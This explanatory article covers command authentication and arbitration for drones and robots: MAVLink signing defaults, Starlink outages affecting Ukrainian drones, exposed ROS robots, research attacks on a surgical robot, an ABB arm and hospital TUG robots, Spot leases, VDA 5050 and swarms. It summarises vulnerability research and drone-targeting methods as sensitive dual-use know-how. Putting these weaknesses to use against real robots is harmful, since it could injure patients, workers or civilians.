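All of this depends on signing being switched on, and PX4 leaves it off by default. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory about this default on 31 March 2026. The advisory, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), classes the problem as missing authentication for a critical function. Anyone who can reach an unsigned MAVLink connection can send any message, including ones that open the autopilot's command line. CISA scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) records a CISA score of 9.3 on a newer scale. CISA lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors, and had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

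CISA names only version 1.16, in a build that its label suggests is for simulation. But PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, written for version 1.17, describes the same default. PX4 says the default is intentional, for development and testing, and leaves drone manufacturers to secure their drones. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* similarly says that other ground stations can change settings and send commands unless the owner activates signing.

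To fix this, somebody therefore has to change the settings on each drone. PX4 accepts the first key from anyone who can reach the drone, because it has no earlier key to check the request against. A stranger who set the key first could lock out the owner, who would then have to remove the key file from the memory card. PX4 advises builders to set the key over a trusted connection, such as a USB cable, before connecting the drone to an open network.

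An open default makes sense on a workbench, where a beginner with a mismatched key would otherwise have a drone that doesn't respond to her commands. It is harder to defend in a product. If a builder forgets a step, the drone will accept commands from strangers but still fly normally, so an ordinary test flight would not reveal the mistake.

### Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

During the war in Ukraine, jamming became routine for drones near the front, and both sides looked for ways to control them without radio. Russian units began to use fibre-optic drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The drone lets out a hair-thin glass fibre from an onboard spool as it flies, often for 10 or 20 kilometres. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so radio jammers do not affect them.

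Control by fibre is close to a return to the factory pendant, since whoever holds the other end of the cable controls the drone. The picture doesn't fade when the drone drops behind a hill or a row of trees, so the operator can see what she is about to hit and still abort in the last second. However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or snap. If it breaks, she loses the picture and the controls at once, and a drone without a backup radio can only follow its programmed behaviour.

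*Terminal guidance* lets a drone continue its attack even if a jammer near the target cuts the radio link. The operator marks a target on the video, and a computer on the drone tracks that part of the image and steers towards it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian to walk into view or for the tracker to switch from a military lorry to the tractor beside it. The operator can cancel the attack only while the link lasts, and if it fails she may not see what happened.

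The guidance is meant to let a drone hit a target protected by a jammer, so making the drone turn away whenever it loses contact, as a factory robot stops when its heartbeat signal disappears, would defeat that purpose. Designers can instead make the drone abandon the attack if the tracker loses its target, or if the drone leaves an area or exceeds a time limit that the operator set beforehand. These rules cover only the changes that somebody foresaw, and policymakers have not yet settled how much of the decision to attack an operator may delegate in advance.

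### Dependence on one satellite network

Satellite internet is hard to jam and lets an operator control a drone at long range. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink for long-range attack drones, supply drones and boats. This gives the company that runs the network a kind of veto over every flight. It can trigger lost link by withdrawing service, without needing a key or sending the drone a command.

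An early dispute concerned Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet near Crimea in September 2022. Space Daily (2026), retelling Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, describes how Musk had satellite coverage withheld and the boats went offline before they arrived. Musk has said that coverage there was never on and that he refused a request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted this correction. In both accounts, one person at a private company decided whether the operators could communicate with their boats.

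An unintended outage can disable a fleet. In August 2025 a global Starlink failure left two dozen US Navy uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, found from internal Navy documents that this was one of several such disruptions. The network had already struggled in April, when a test with many vehicles needed more data than it could carry, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Jeans that the department uses several resilient systems, but the boats in the August test evidently had no effective substitute and were left to drift, which is fairly safe for a boat in open water.

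In October 2026, Ukraine's forces were using drones connected through Starshield, a military version of Starlink that the Pentagon funds and SpaceX operates. On the night of 14 October, terminals moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour began to lose their connection. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* describes drones worth millions of dollars drifting until they crashed. A Ukrainian corps quoted in *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) reported gaps of 10 to 20 seconds even at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, during which a drone travels about 300 to 670 metres. Ukrainian officials said they had received no warning.

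Ukraine's defence ministry declared the service restored the next morning, but the speed limit persisted. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 17 October that, according to President Zelensky, drones were still losing the connection above 161 kilometres an hour, or 100 miles an hour. The round figure in miles suggests a setting rather than a fault, as does a test Zelensky described in which terminals worked without interruption at 180 kilometres an hour inside the European Union. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега, in *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна*, dates the full restoration to 24 October, when the ministry reported stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour.

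The limit came back in early November and affected the drones that Ukraine sends to intercept Russian jet-powered drones, which fly at roughly 330 to 600 kilometres an hour. An interceptor held below 161 kilometres an hour cannot catch them. Ukrainian commanders cited by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, said they were losing more drones and giving up some planned missions, according to UA.NEWS's *Zakłócenia w działaniu systemu Starshield mogą utrudnić powstrzymanie ofensywy Rosji*. In late November the restrictions still applied over Russian-occupied territory.

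It remains unclear who imposed the limits. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports the first denials. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and that its military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits. An anonymous White House official said the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. Hindustan Times reports that SpaceX had first told Ukrainian officers it was a technical error. The same article cites a US government source who said that the October decision bypassed the Pentagon, and that SpaceX partly restored service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance. That account suggests SpaceX was responsible, but it comes from one unnamed official in a government that also had reason to deflect blame.

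Musk also claimed that Ukraine's military had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian network for drone strikes, but Ukrainian officials disputed this, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). A network operator can have good reasons to police moving terminals. For example, The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals* reports that Russia has covertly fitted Starlink terminals to its drone boats. But a speed limit is a crude way to police terminals because it stops every fast drone in the area, whoever owns it.

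These drones needed a second link from a different company, or a lost-link behaviour suited to this failure. Better cryptography would not have kept them in the air. A drone that slowed down when it lost contact might have recovered the connection, if its crew had known in advance that speed was the cause. A contract could at least require notice of new limits and name the official who may order them. Nine US senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the outages, but the office declined and suggested they ask the Air Force and Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026).

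## Research, hospital and factory robots join networks, 2007 to 2026

Unlike long-range drones, which had their own radio links, robots in laboratories, hospitals and factories joined ordinary computer networks. They shared these networks with laptops and printers, and were sometimes exposed to the whole internet by accident. Many of the engineers who connected them assumed that anyone on the network had a right to be there, much as factories had assumed about anyone inside the fence. Between 2015 and 2022, several groups of researchers tested that assumption on working robots and found it unreliable.

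### Nodes, topics and the master

The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is a free collection of software for building robots. Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company, introduced it in 2007, and university laboratories around the world adopted it. A robot that uses ROS runs many small programs called *nodes*. One might read the camera while another plans a route and a third drives the wheels. Nodes exchange messages through named streams called *topics*. For example, the camera node publishes pictures on one topic, and any node that needs pictures subscribes to it.

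In the first version of ROS, a program called the *master* keeps the list of topics. To drive the robot, a planner registers with the master as a publisher of velocity commands. The master gives the planner's address to the wheel node, which connects to the planner and runs the wheels at the speeds it receives. The two nodes can run on different computers, so a small robot can use the processing power of a larger computer elsewhere in the building.

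ROS did not check identity or permission, so the master accepted any node that could reach it. A stranger's laptop on the same network could register as a second publisher of velocity commands, and the wheel node would carry out its messages along with the planner's. ROS had no built-in rule for choosing between the two publishers.

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers of ROS deliberately left out security because they had no clear picture of the threats and were not security specialists. They did not intend robots to be exposed to the open internet. The foundation that maintained ROS recommended a virtual private network, and every PR2, an early ROS research robot, came with one already configured. Access was therefore checked only at the edge of the network, and each laboratory was responsible for keeping outsiders off its own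 network.

### Looking for open robots

In 2017, the security firm IOActive reported weak or missing authentication in several robot models. To find out how many research robots were exposed, DeMarinis and colleagues scanned all of the roughly 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They found 144, 122 and 102 computers running an open Robot Operating System (ROS) master in successive scans, across 28 countries. More than 70% of them were on university or research institution networks.

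Far fewer looked like complete robots, with sensors and moving parts. The three scans found 19, 13 and 12 of these, and a larger number of simulations and idle masters. These counts are estimates, because the team read only topic names and did not connect to any robot without permission. Many machines were online for only hours or days, and only 41 appeared in all three scans, so any single scan probably missed many.

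Two of the exposed robots belonged to the team itself. One was a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. The researchers had opened a path through their router to work on it remotely and did not close it when the project ended, so it stayed open for several months. From outside, they could send positions to the arm joints and change the settings that keep the arm steady, but they could not see through the cameras because the router blocked the connections the images needed. With the Predator, outsiders could watch but not steer.

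The University of Washington let the team test Herb2, a mobile robot with arms that had been reachable during an important demonstration. They watched its camera at about 1.5 pictures a second and made it speak. They could not move its neck until the laboratory gave them the file defining the format of neck commands. ROS compares formats to catch mismatched software, not to keep intruders out, and many robots use standard formats that anyone can download. The laboratory said some neck positions could have damaged the robot.

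### Between the surgeon and the robot

The Raven II is a research robot for remote surgery, with two arms that each have seven degrees of freedom. Its developers had already tried it in the Mojave Desert, where a drone carried the last stretch of the link. A surgeon working over such a link cannot rely on a closed network.

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues connected an extra computer to the network between the surgeon's console and the robot. Twenty engineering students moved rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. Three participants took 33 to 65 seconds without added delay, and 72 to 745 seconds when the computer only delayed messages, by varying amounts up to about 0.7 seconds. Bonaci and colleagues report an average fivefold slowdown, although the times they print for these three participants work out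 closer to sevenfold.

The students coped better with lost messages, because the console sends about a thousand a second. The robot became difficult to use when 55% were lost at random, and almost useless at 90%. When the computer altered commands, one student in a group of five seems not to have noticed, and the others adjusted within about a second and a half, even when it swapped the left and right arms. When it combined several alterations at random, students dropped blocks or moved the arms out of the permitted area.

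The Raven II also accepted correctly formed commands from any source. Messages had numbers so the robot could discard late arrivals, but nothing tied the numbers to the surgeon's console, so a second sender could take over from the surgeon completely. Bonaci and colleagues thought this was almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix.

The emergency stop added to the danger. The robot's software halts everything if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. This protects the patient from a slip of the surgeon's hand, but an attacker could trigger the stop repeatedly to keep the operation from continuing, which could seriously harm the patient. It is probably sensible to let anyone in the room press the physical button, but to authenticate every network command before it reaches the software that triggers a stop.

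To test encryption as a remedy, Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the traffic with AES, a standard method, on an ordinary desktop processor. Processor use did not rise noticeably, and memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes. They ran the test on a separate computer rather than on the console and the robot, so the figures are only a guide. They doubted that the whole video stream could be encrypted fast enough, and proposed authenticating every message as the minimum. Telesurgery has an advantage here because staff at both ends can agree on a secret by telephone.

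### An arm on the factory network

A factory arm has a wired stop and a fence, but its controller may still be open to attack over the network. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro examined an ABB arm and its control cabinet. They took over the controller's main computer from the network without a valid password. The flaws were of well-known types, including fixed passwords shared by every unit, memory-handling errors, and software that the controller loaded without checking a signature.

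They then looked at what an intruder could do with the arm. They halved one setting in the program that corrects the first joint's position, and told the arm to move in a straight line. It strayed by less than 2 millimetres, which an operator would probably not notice but is enough to ruin the part on some jobs. They also altered the teach pendant to show the motors off and the robot in manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic. They did not carry out a third attack, meant to make the arm damage itself, because of the cost. A technician who normally ran the robot reviewed the altered settings and confirmed they would be destructive.

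*Rogue Robots*, a longer report on the same research, includes ABB's reply. ABB said that the pendant's display was "for information only" and not part of the safety system, and that anyone who entered the fenced area in automatic mode would trigger a protective stop, whatever the screen showed. This is a good answer for an arm with a working fence, but a weaker one for collaborative arms, which work beside people without a fence. The researchers found signs that one of ABB's collaborative arms could change mode entirely in software, but they had no such arm to test.

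The fence may also not work as intended. Quarta and colleagues sent questions to 50 specialists and got 20 replies. About 60% of those who replied had customised the safety measures on their robots, 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet, and 28% did not enforce access rules on the controller. More than half did not consider an attack realistic. The researchers note that 20 replies are too few for firm percentages. Their search of public internet indexes provides independent evidence of internet exposure, having found 28 exposed devices from five robot makers.

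Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* later provided evidence for ABB's side. It describes a flaw in the ROS-Industrial software that connects ROS to factory arms. An intruder could move the arm violently enough for the gripper to fall off if the safety system was badly set up. With a correct setup, the intruder could still interrupt production and cause small unintended movements, but would struggle to do damage. The wired protections from before robots were networked still limit the harm, provided nobody has bypassed them.

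ABB fixed the most serious flaws in software updates. It did not strengthen the weak protection of stored passwords, because it regarded user accounts as a way to prevent mistakes rather than to keep out intruders. Even the fixes may take years to reach the robots. A manager at FANUC, another robot maker, said unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 a minute, so a factory has good reason to postpone an update that might stop the line. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the 2017 study, describes many such devices as legacy systems that owners cannot promptly replace. The problem also did not appear urgent, as Trend Micro told RoboticsTomorrow (2017) that it knew of no one exploiting such flaws.

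### The hospital's delivery robots

Aethon's TUG is a wheeled robot that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals, opening doors and calling lifts by itself. A central computer, the Home Base Server, controls all the TUGs at a site, so anyone who controls the server can command the whole fleet. In 2022 a researcher from the security company Cynerio, working at a customer's hospital, noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. According to SC Media's *5 critical zero-days found in Aethon TUG smart robots*, the traffic led the researcher to a server with an open web page showing information about the robots and the hospital.

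The server had a login page, but its checks ran in the user's web browser, where the user could change them or avoid them by connecting to the server directly. When the researchers bypassed these checks, the server made none of its own. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* lists five flaws. One, which CISA scored 9.8 out of 10, let anybody who could reach the server take control of the robots. Two were missing authorisation checks, which meant a stranger could create an administrator or read the stored, scrambled passwords. An attacker could use the last two to plant harmful code in pages that hospital staff would open.

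Cynerio (2022) warned that intruders could have delayed medicines, blocked lifts and watched patients through the cameras. Cynerio sells security to hospitals and had an interest in making the risks sound dramatic, but the warning about lifts deserves attention because a lift that accepts calls from a TUG cannot detect whether an intruder sent the robot. CISA knew of no public attack tools for the flaws.

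Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of its server software and checked that every site had a working firewall. Cynerio reported that some hospitals also needed new firmware and a new operating system on their robots. A fleet controlled by one server is easy to take over, but the maker can also repair much of it in one place, which it can't do with several hundred separate robot arms.

### Refusing the camera

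ROS 2, first fully released in December 2017, has no master. Its nodes find one another through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard that defence and industrial systems already used. DDS alone doesn't keep out unauthorised nodes, but an extension called DDS-Security adds authentication, access control and encryption. A set of tools called SROS2 creates the files the extension needs.

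Take a small robot with three programs, each in its own process, whose builder has written these permissions.

| Program | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Pictures | Camera settings |
| Planner | Velocity commands | Pictures, wheel positions |
| Wheel driver | Wheel positions | Velocity commands |

Suppose an intruder gains control of the camera program and tries to drive the robot with it.

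1. Before the robot goes into use, the builder gives each program a private key, a certificate with its name, and a signed file listing its permissions. The keys that sign these documents stay off the robot.
2. When the robot starts, the programs exchange certificates and permission files. Each proves that it holds its private key by signing a random number that the other has just chosen, so a recording of an earlier exchange is useless. The programs then agree on shared keys.
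3. The camera program asks its DDS software to open the velocity topic for publishing. The software finds no such right in the permission file and refuses.
4. The intruder replaces the camera's DDS software with a version that doesn't refuse. The wheel driver then makes the same check on the camera's permission file and rejects the connection. The intruder cannot add the right to the file without spoiling its signature.

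The TUG lacked the fourth step, because its only check ran on the sender's side. The builder can also choose the protection for each topic. Velocity commands mainly need authentication, while a hospital would want its pictures both authenticated and encrypted.

In ROS 2, programs that share a process also share permissions. A builder who loads the camera and planner programs into one process, which is common for speed, therefore allows the camera program to send drive commands. Permissions also apply to topics, not to the contents of messages, so the planner can publish any velocity, and a separate safety limit has to catch the dangerous ones.

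### Replacing a permission

Suppose the builder mistakenly gives the camera permission to publish velocity commands, then issues a corrected permissions file. The old file still has a valid signature, so an intruder who kept a copy can replay it through the camera. A wheel driver that checks only the signature and dates will accept the old file until it expires.

In 2022 Gelei Deng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built a formal model of ROS 2's security to look for problems of this kind. They searched it with a model checker, a program that works through the sequences of events a model allows. They found four flaws, including weaknesses in how permissions are replaced and withdrawn, and confirmed them on simulated and physical robots.

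Short expiry periods reduce the risk, but a robot that spends a month in a basement without a connection may have no valid permissions when it restarts. The wheel driver could instead store the highest version number it has received, or check a list of withdrawn permissions like the one in the army command system described earlier.

### Why builders leave it off

ROS 2 leaves these protections off unless the builder enables them, and it is unclear how many working robots have them on. Surve and colleagues found that about a third of the 89 papers in their humanoid survey dealt with the security of ROS or DDS. Products have lagged behind this research, and DDS flaws have also turned up in Unitree's walking robots.

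Speed is a common reason for leaving robot messages unencrypted. The time encryption takes depends mostly on the size of the message. A velocity command in ROS is 48 bytes of numbers, and a modest processor that encrypts 50 megabytes a second would need about a millionth of a second for it, plus some fixed overhead. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600 bytes and would take the same processor about 18 milliseconds.

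time per picture = 921,600 ÷ 50,000,000 = about 18 milliseconds

At 30 pictures a second, a new one arrives every 33 milliseconds, so encryption would take more than half the processor's time. A processor with built-in circuits that encrypt a gigabyte a second would need less than 1 millisecond per picture. The objection to encryption is therefore somewhat reasonable for video on small, old computers but hardly applies to commands, and a builder can protect the two differently. Starting up also takes longer, because every pair of programs has to authenticate, and fifty programs make 1,225 pairs.

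Convenience is probably the bigger reason people turn security off. If a builder leaves one line out of a permission file, two programs fail to connect. This looks like any other bug, and encryption makes it harder to inspect the messages to find the cause. A student with a demonstration due in a few days will turn security off. SROS2 can generate much of the permission file from a running robot, but the file will also permit any unwanted communication that was happening at the time.

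Some engineers would rather protect the network than every program on it. DeMarinis and colleagues suspected that, for most robots, blocking outside traffic to the master would do more good than a complicated system of identities and permissions. This was fair advice for a laboratory in 2018, because the security add-on for the first ROS was still experimental. But a firewall does not protect against an infected laptop already inside the network, and Quarta and colleagues recommend that a controller treat messages from its own connected parts as if they came from outside.

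Quarta and colleagues complained in 2017 that no safety standard for industrial robots explicitly covered deliberate attacks. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, which applies to new robots, explicitly covers attacks that could affect safety. Some older robots still run the original ROS, whose last release lost support in May 2025. They will accept a velocity command from any machine that can reach their ROS master, as ROS robots did in 2007. Their owners have to keep them on a closed network, or rebuild their software on ROS 2 and turn on its security features.

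## Fleets with several commanders, 2010s to 2026

Certificates and permission files block unauthorized commands, but they don't resolve conflicts between authorized ones. For example, the scheduling program may send the parcel robot to dock 4 while the shift supervisor tells it to wait, a technician steers it aside with a tablet, and the fire alarm signals all robots to leave the corridors. Every message is genuine, recent and permitted, so the robot needs an arbitration rule to choose among them.

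The simplest rule for a robot with several commanders is to obey the latest command. But conflicting messages from two operators can make the robot turn back and forth, and a delayed message can undo a newer decision. Ranking the commanders avoids this, but when a higher-ranked supervisor is silent, the robot has no signal showing whether they have finished or are still deciding. Designers have therefore given each robot one commander at a time, put a whole fleet under one program, or had different manufacturers' fleet managers negotiate.

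### Owning Spot for a while

The American company Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged robot, in 2020. To move Spot, a program must first hold a *lease*, a temporary right to be the robot's only commander. Under the rules in Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program can acquire the lease if nobody else has it, and must then keep renewing it. If the renewals stop for long enough, the lease goes stale and another program may acquire it. If the first program returns before another program acquires the lease, its lease becomes valid again.

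Programs that only read from the robot don't need a lease, so several people can watch its cameras while one drives. A lease can also cover just the arm, the gripper or the legs.

Each lease carries a list of whole numbers. The first number goes up whenever the robot issues a new lease. A holder can delegate to another program, such as the one that plans Spot's route, by adding a number to the end of the list. To compare two commands, the robot reads their lists from the left until the numbers differ, then treats the command with the higher number as newer. A lease numbered 6, 1 is therefore newer than one numbered 5, 13.

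Suppose Mira is walking Spot through a plant with a tablet. Ben, in the control room, sees a lorry coming and takes over.

| Time of arrival | Sender | Instruction | Lease numbers | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02.1 | Mira's tablet | Walk forward | 5, 12 | Accepts |
| 10:14:05.0 | Ben's computer | Take the lease | None yet | Issues lease 6 to Ben |
| 10:14:05.4 | Ben's computer | Stand still | 6, 1 | Accepts |
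| 10:14:05.9 | Mira's tablet | Walk forward | 5, 13 | Refuses |

Mira sent her last command before Ben took over, but the Wi-Fi delayed it until afterwards. If Spot had followed whichever command arrived last, it would have walked towards the lorry. Spot refused the command instead, and the refusal includes the name of the current owner, so Mira's tablet can show that Ben has control.

The lease doesn't rank people. Ben took it by force with a separate request, and Mira could take it back the same way. Boston Dynamics advises that only a human who knows what they are taking control from should use this request, but other companies' software can make it easy to use by accident. In a DroneDeploy inspection program, the "acquire" function takes the lease by force if another program has it. A technician who clicks on it may think she is asking for a robot that no one is using. Each site therefore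 needs its own rule about who may take control from whom.

### The right to stop Spot

Stopping Spot does not require the lease. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that depends on regular check-ins from one or more registered programs, called *endpoints*. The motors can have power only while every endpoint has checked in on time and none has sent a stop command. The command can either cut motor power immediately or make the robot sit down first.

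At each check-in, the robot supplies a new number, and the endpoint must return it with every bit reversed. Replaying an old check-in fails because the number has changed. But the calculation involves no secret, so a correct answer shows only that a working program is at the other end. The robot has to establish separately whose program it is.

A change of driver doesn't change the endpoints. If Mira's tablet is an endpoint and she switches it off after Ben takes over, Spot loses motor power when the tablet's time limit runs out. Ben should have Spot sit down before he replaces her tablet with his computer, because setting a new list of endpoints cuts power immediately.

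The protection also depends on the settings. Boston Dynamics allows a time limit of up to 65,530 seconds (over 18 hours) on the endpoint that the robot's firmware monitors, and a stop that takes that long to detect a dead connection is useless as a safeguard. Since software release 3.3, builders can also run Spot without the service. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a physical button at the back of the robot's body that cuts motor power.

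A newer service lets each program set a timetable for what the robot does when it loses contact. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to walk back after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. At one metre a second, it would walk only about 10 metres before the motors stopped, so the times need to suit the site. A program can tie its timetable to its lease, so that the robot deletes the timetable when it issues a new lease. Otherwise, Mira's countdown could stop the robot while Ben was driving it.

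### One fleet manager

Under VDA 5050, the German interface for warehouse robots, each robot normally takes orders from one commander, the fleet manager. The previous version (VDA, 2024) called it "master control". The robot reports back in state messages, which it sends whenever something important changes and at least every 30 seconds. These messages give its current order, the last point it passed, the points ahead, any errors, and whether a person has taken control.

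Suppose a robot holds order 1234, update 0. The fleet manager has released points F, D and G, and plans to continue through B and H. To extend the route, it sends update 1, which repeats G and then releases B and H. The robot checks that the new section starts where its released route ends. If it has missed an update, the points don't match and it rejects the message. This lets the robot detect gaps that it would miss by checking the update number alone. The fleet manager can change planned points but not released ones, because the robot may already have driven past them.

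If a different order arrives while the robot is busy, the robot rejects it and continues with the current one. A second scheduler therefore can't displace the first by accident, because somebody has to cancel the current order before the robot will accept another. But the robot can't tell the two schedulers apart. Each message's header identifies the robot by maker and serial number but doesn't identify the sender, and VDA acknowledges that a robot can't verify who sent an instruction for immediate action.

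A robot treats any program that the message broker allows to publish orders as its fleet manager. If a company runs an old and a new fleet manager side by side while it changes systems, either can cancel the other's orders. To prevent this, the company can give each program its own identity at the broker and let only one of them publish to a given robot. VDA notes that connections to the broker typically use TLS, a standard method of encryption and authentication.

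VDA's operating modes settle disputes between the fleet manager and people beside the robot.

| Mode | Who moves the robot | What happens to its order |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fleet manager | Continues |
| Semi-automatic | Fleet manager, with a person setting the speed | Continues |
| Intervened | A person at the robot's controls | Waits, then resumes |
| Manual | A person at the robot's controls | Robot deletes it |
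| Service | Authorised staff, who can change its settings | Robot deletes it |

In intervened mode, the fleet manager may cancel the order or send new ones for later, but may not give any other immediate instruction. If the technician switches straight back to automatic, the robot continues with its order, so she should step clear before switching.

Many robots have a pause button, but on some of them the fleet management software can override it with a resume command. If someone pauses a robot to free a trapped strap, the software could remotely restart it while they are working. Only the emergency stop, which holds until someone deliberately releases it, is meant for this kind of task.

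Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, adds zones for robots that plan their own routes. Before entering a *release zone*, a robot must request permission from the fleet manager, even if its order already includes points inside. The permission can have an expiry time. If the fleet manager withdraws the permission, it must keep treating the permission as valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal, because the message may not have arrived.

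### Fleets that negotiate

A hospital may buy cleaning robots from one company and delivery robots from another, each with its own fleet manager. Open-RMF is free software for coordinating such fleets. Its maintainers argued in ROSCon's *The State of Open-RMF* (2024) that central command is not always possible in these buildings. The fleets may have different installers, and some makers let outsiders control very little.

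Each fleet manager connects to Open-RMF through a program called a *fleet adapter* and reports where its robots are due to be and when. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how a shared traffic schedule compares these plans and notifies the fleet managers of any conflict. Each one then submits its preferred routes, and the others reply with routes that fit around them. A program called the judge, which the company installing the system provides, picks the best combination.

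Suppose a delivery robot needs a narrow corridor from 10:00:00 to 10:00:40, and a cleaner needs it from 10:00:20 to 10:01:20. The cleaner waits 20 seconds if the delivery robot goes first, and the delivery robot waits 80 seconds if the cleaner does, so a judge that minimises total delay sends the delivery robot first. A judge can also favour urgent work, in which case a fleet manager with an emergency task can enter a conflicting route to force a negotiation that it will win. Whoever writes the judge's rules therefore decides most disputes in advance, and a fleet manager that labels every task urgent could gain an unfair share of the corridors.

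Open-RMF can choose every route for a fully connected fleet, but it can only pause and resume the robots of a less open one. Other fleets only report their positions. OSRF allows at most one such fleet in a shared space, because two fleets that can't give way to each other will probably block each other.

Building systems can also command robots. ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* records that since 2020 adapters for fully controlled fleets have responded to an emergency alarm, which overrides the ordinary schedule. The maintainers have also added locks that admit only one robot at a time to awkward spots such as a cart pick-up point, even if negotiation would allow more. In 2024 they considered the software suitable for hospitals, hotels and airports, but not yet for densely packed warehouses.

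### When the server fails

Spot compares the lease numbers itself, so it needs no central server to decide who controls it. If the driver's computer fails, its lease goes stale and a colleague can take over. If that computer was also a stop endpoint, the robot loses motor power when the time limit passes, and the colleague has to set up the stop service again before the robot can walk.

When a VDA fleet manager fails, its robots receive no more releases and stop at their last released points. The broker announces when a robot drops out, but VDA defines no equivalent announcement for the fleet manager. A robot waiting outside a release zone stays out because its request goes unanswered. A robot already inside when its permission expires follows a fallback that the site chose beforehand.

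Released points do not expire, so a robot that has stood behind an obstacle for an hour could still drive on when the obstacle moves, even though the traffic around it has changed. Releasing a shorter route limits this risk but makes the robot stop more often on a slow network. Recovery is fairly easy, since a replacement fleet manager can use the robots' state messages to determine each connected robot's current order and position within about 30 seconds.

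Fleets in an Open-RMF building can negotiate with each other, but they still depend on a shared server. If the shared schedule fails, the robot makers' own fleet managers can keep running but no longer receive warnings of conflicts. Their robots' obstacle sensors should still prevent most collisions, but they can't prevent two robots from meeting in a narrow corridor and waiting for each other. New connections also fail. In the support thread *Integration using fleet adapter template*, a user's adapter would not start because the schedule program was not running. In another thread, *Custom RMF package development*, a developer wrote that part of the software was meant to let builders distribute traffic management among robots, but that this was difficult in practice.

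### Who gave the command

If Spot had knocked someone over at 10:14, an investigator would need to know whose command it was following. VDA's messages would not be enough, because they don't identify the sender. They do carry a time and a counter that rises by one with each message, so a gap in the count shows that a message is missing. The sender proves its identity to the broker, so the broker has to record that identity with every message.

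The other two systems keep more of this information. A Spot lease lists the programs that have held it. Open-RMF's developers added the initiator and time of request to task bookings in August 2023, according to the change history on ROS Index. But a program name such as "Control room" could refer to anybody on the shift, unless each operator logs in separately.

A useful log entry records the full command, the authenticated sender, the person or program the sender acted for, the robot, and when the command was sent and received. It also records the lease or operating mode in force, whether the robot accepted the command, and what the robot then did. The log should include refused commands. Without Mira's refused command, it would appear that she stopped trying to drive when Ben took over. The log should also include changes to permissions, time limits and stop endpoints, because a change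 made long before an accident can determine the outcome.

Clocks are often out of sync. If Mira's tablet ran three seconds fast, she would seem to have sent her last command after the takeover. The lease numbers would still show that she sent it under the old lease.

Someone who controls the server could also rewrite the log. To make this detectable, each entry can include a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one, unless they recompute every later hash. Even then, the recomputed hashes would not match a copy of a recent hash kept on another organisation's computer.

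### Groups without a commander

A *swarm* is a group of robots that act on what they sense and what their neighbours report, without a central commander. A swarm has no central server that can fail, but also no commander to overrule a member that sends false reports. Engineers call such a member *Byzantine*, whether it is broken or malicious.

One robot that reports a false value can greatly distort a simple average. For example, if seven robots estimate that 25% of a floor is white and an eighth reports 100%, the average rises from 25% to about 34%.

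average = (7 × 25% + 100%) ÷ 8 = about 34%

The swarm could use the middle value instead, which would still be 25%. But the liar could keep sending reports, or invent extra robots to outvote the honest ones.

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made false reports cost tokens. Their robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles, estimated the share of white ones and recorded their estimates in a *blockchain*. This is a chained log like the one described above, except that the robots maintain it together and each can hold a copy. A program stored in the log applied the same rules to every report.

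To submit an estimate, a robot had to stake digital tokens. If the estimate was close enough to the group's, the robot got its stake back and could earn more. Otherwise it lost the stake. For example, a robot that started with 40 tokens and staked 10 each time would have to stop after four rejected estimates in a row. Inventing fake robots doesn't help a liar if the fake robots start with no tokens.

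In experiments with up to 24 physical robots, the swarm kept its blockchain running and neutralised the Byzantine robots' effect on the shared estimate. Strobel and colleagues also simulated more than 100 robots to study larger swarms and longer runs. This is good evidence that small robots can enforce such rules without a server, but only for a task where they all measure the same thing. A warehouse robot that reports a spill in one aisle may be the only one that has seen it, and a test based on agreement could penalise it for a correct report.

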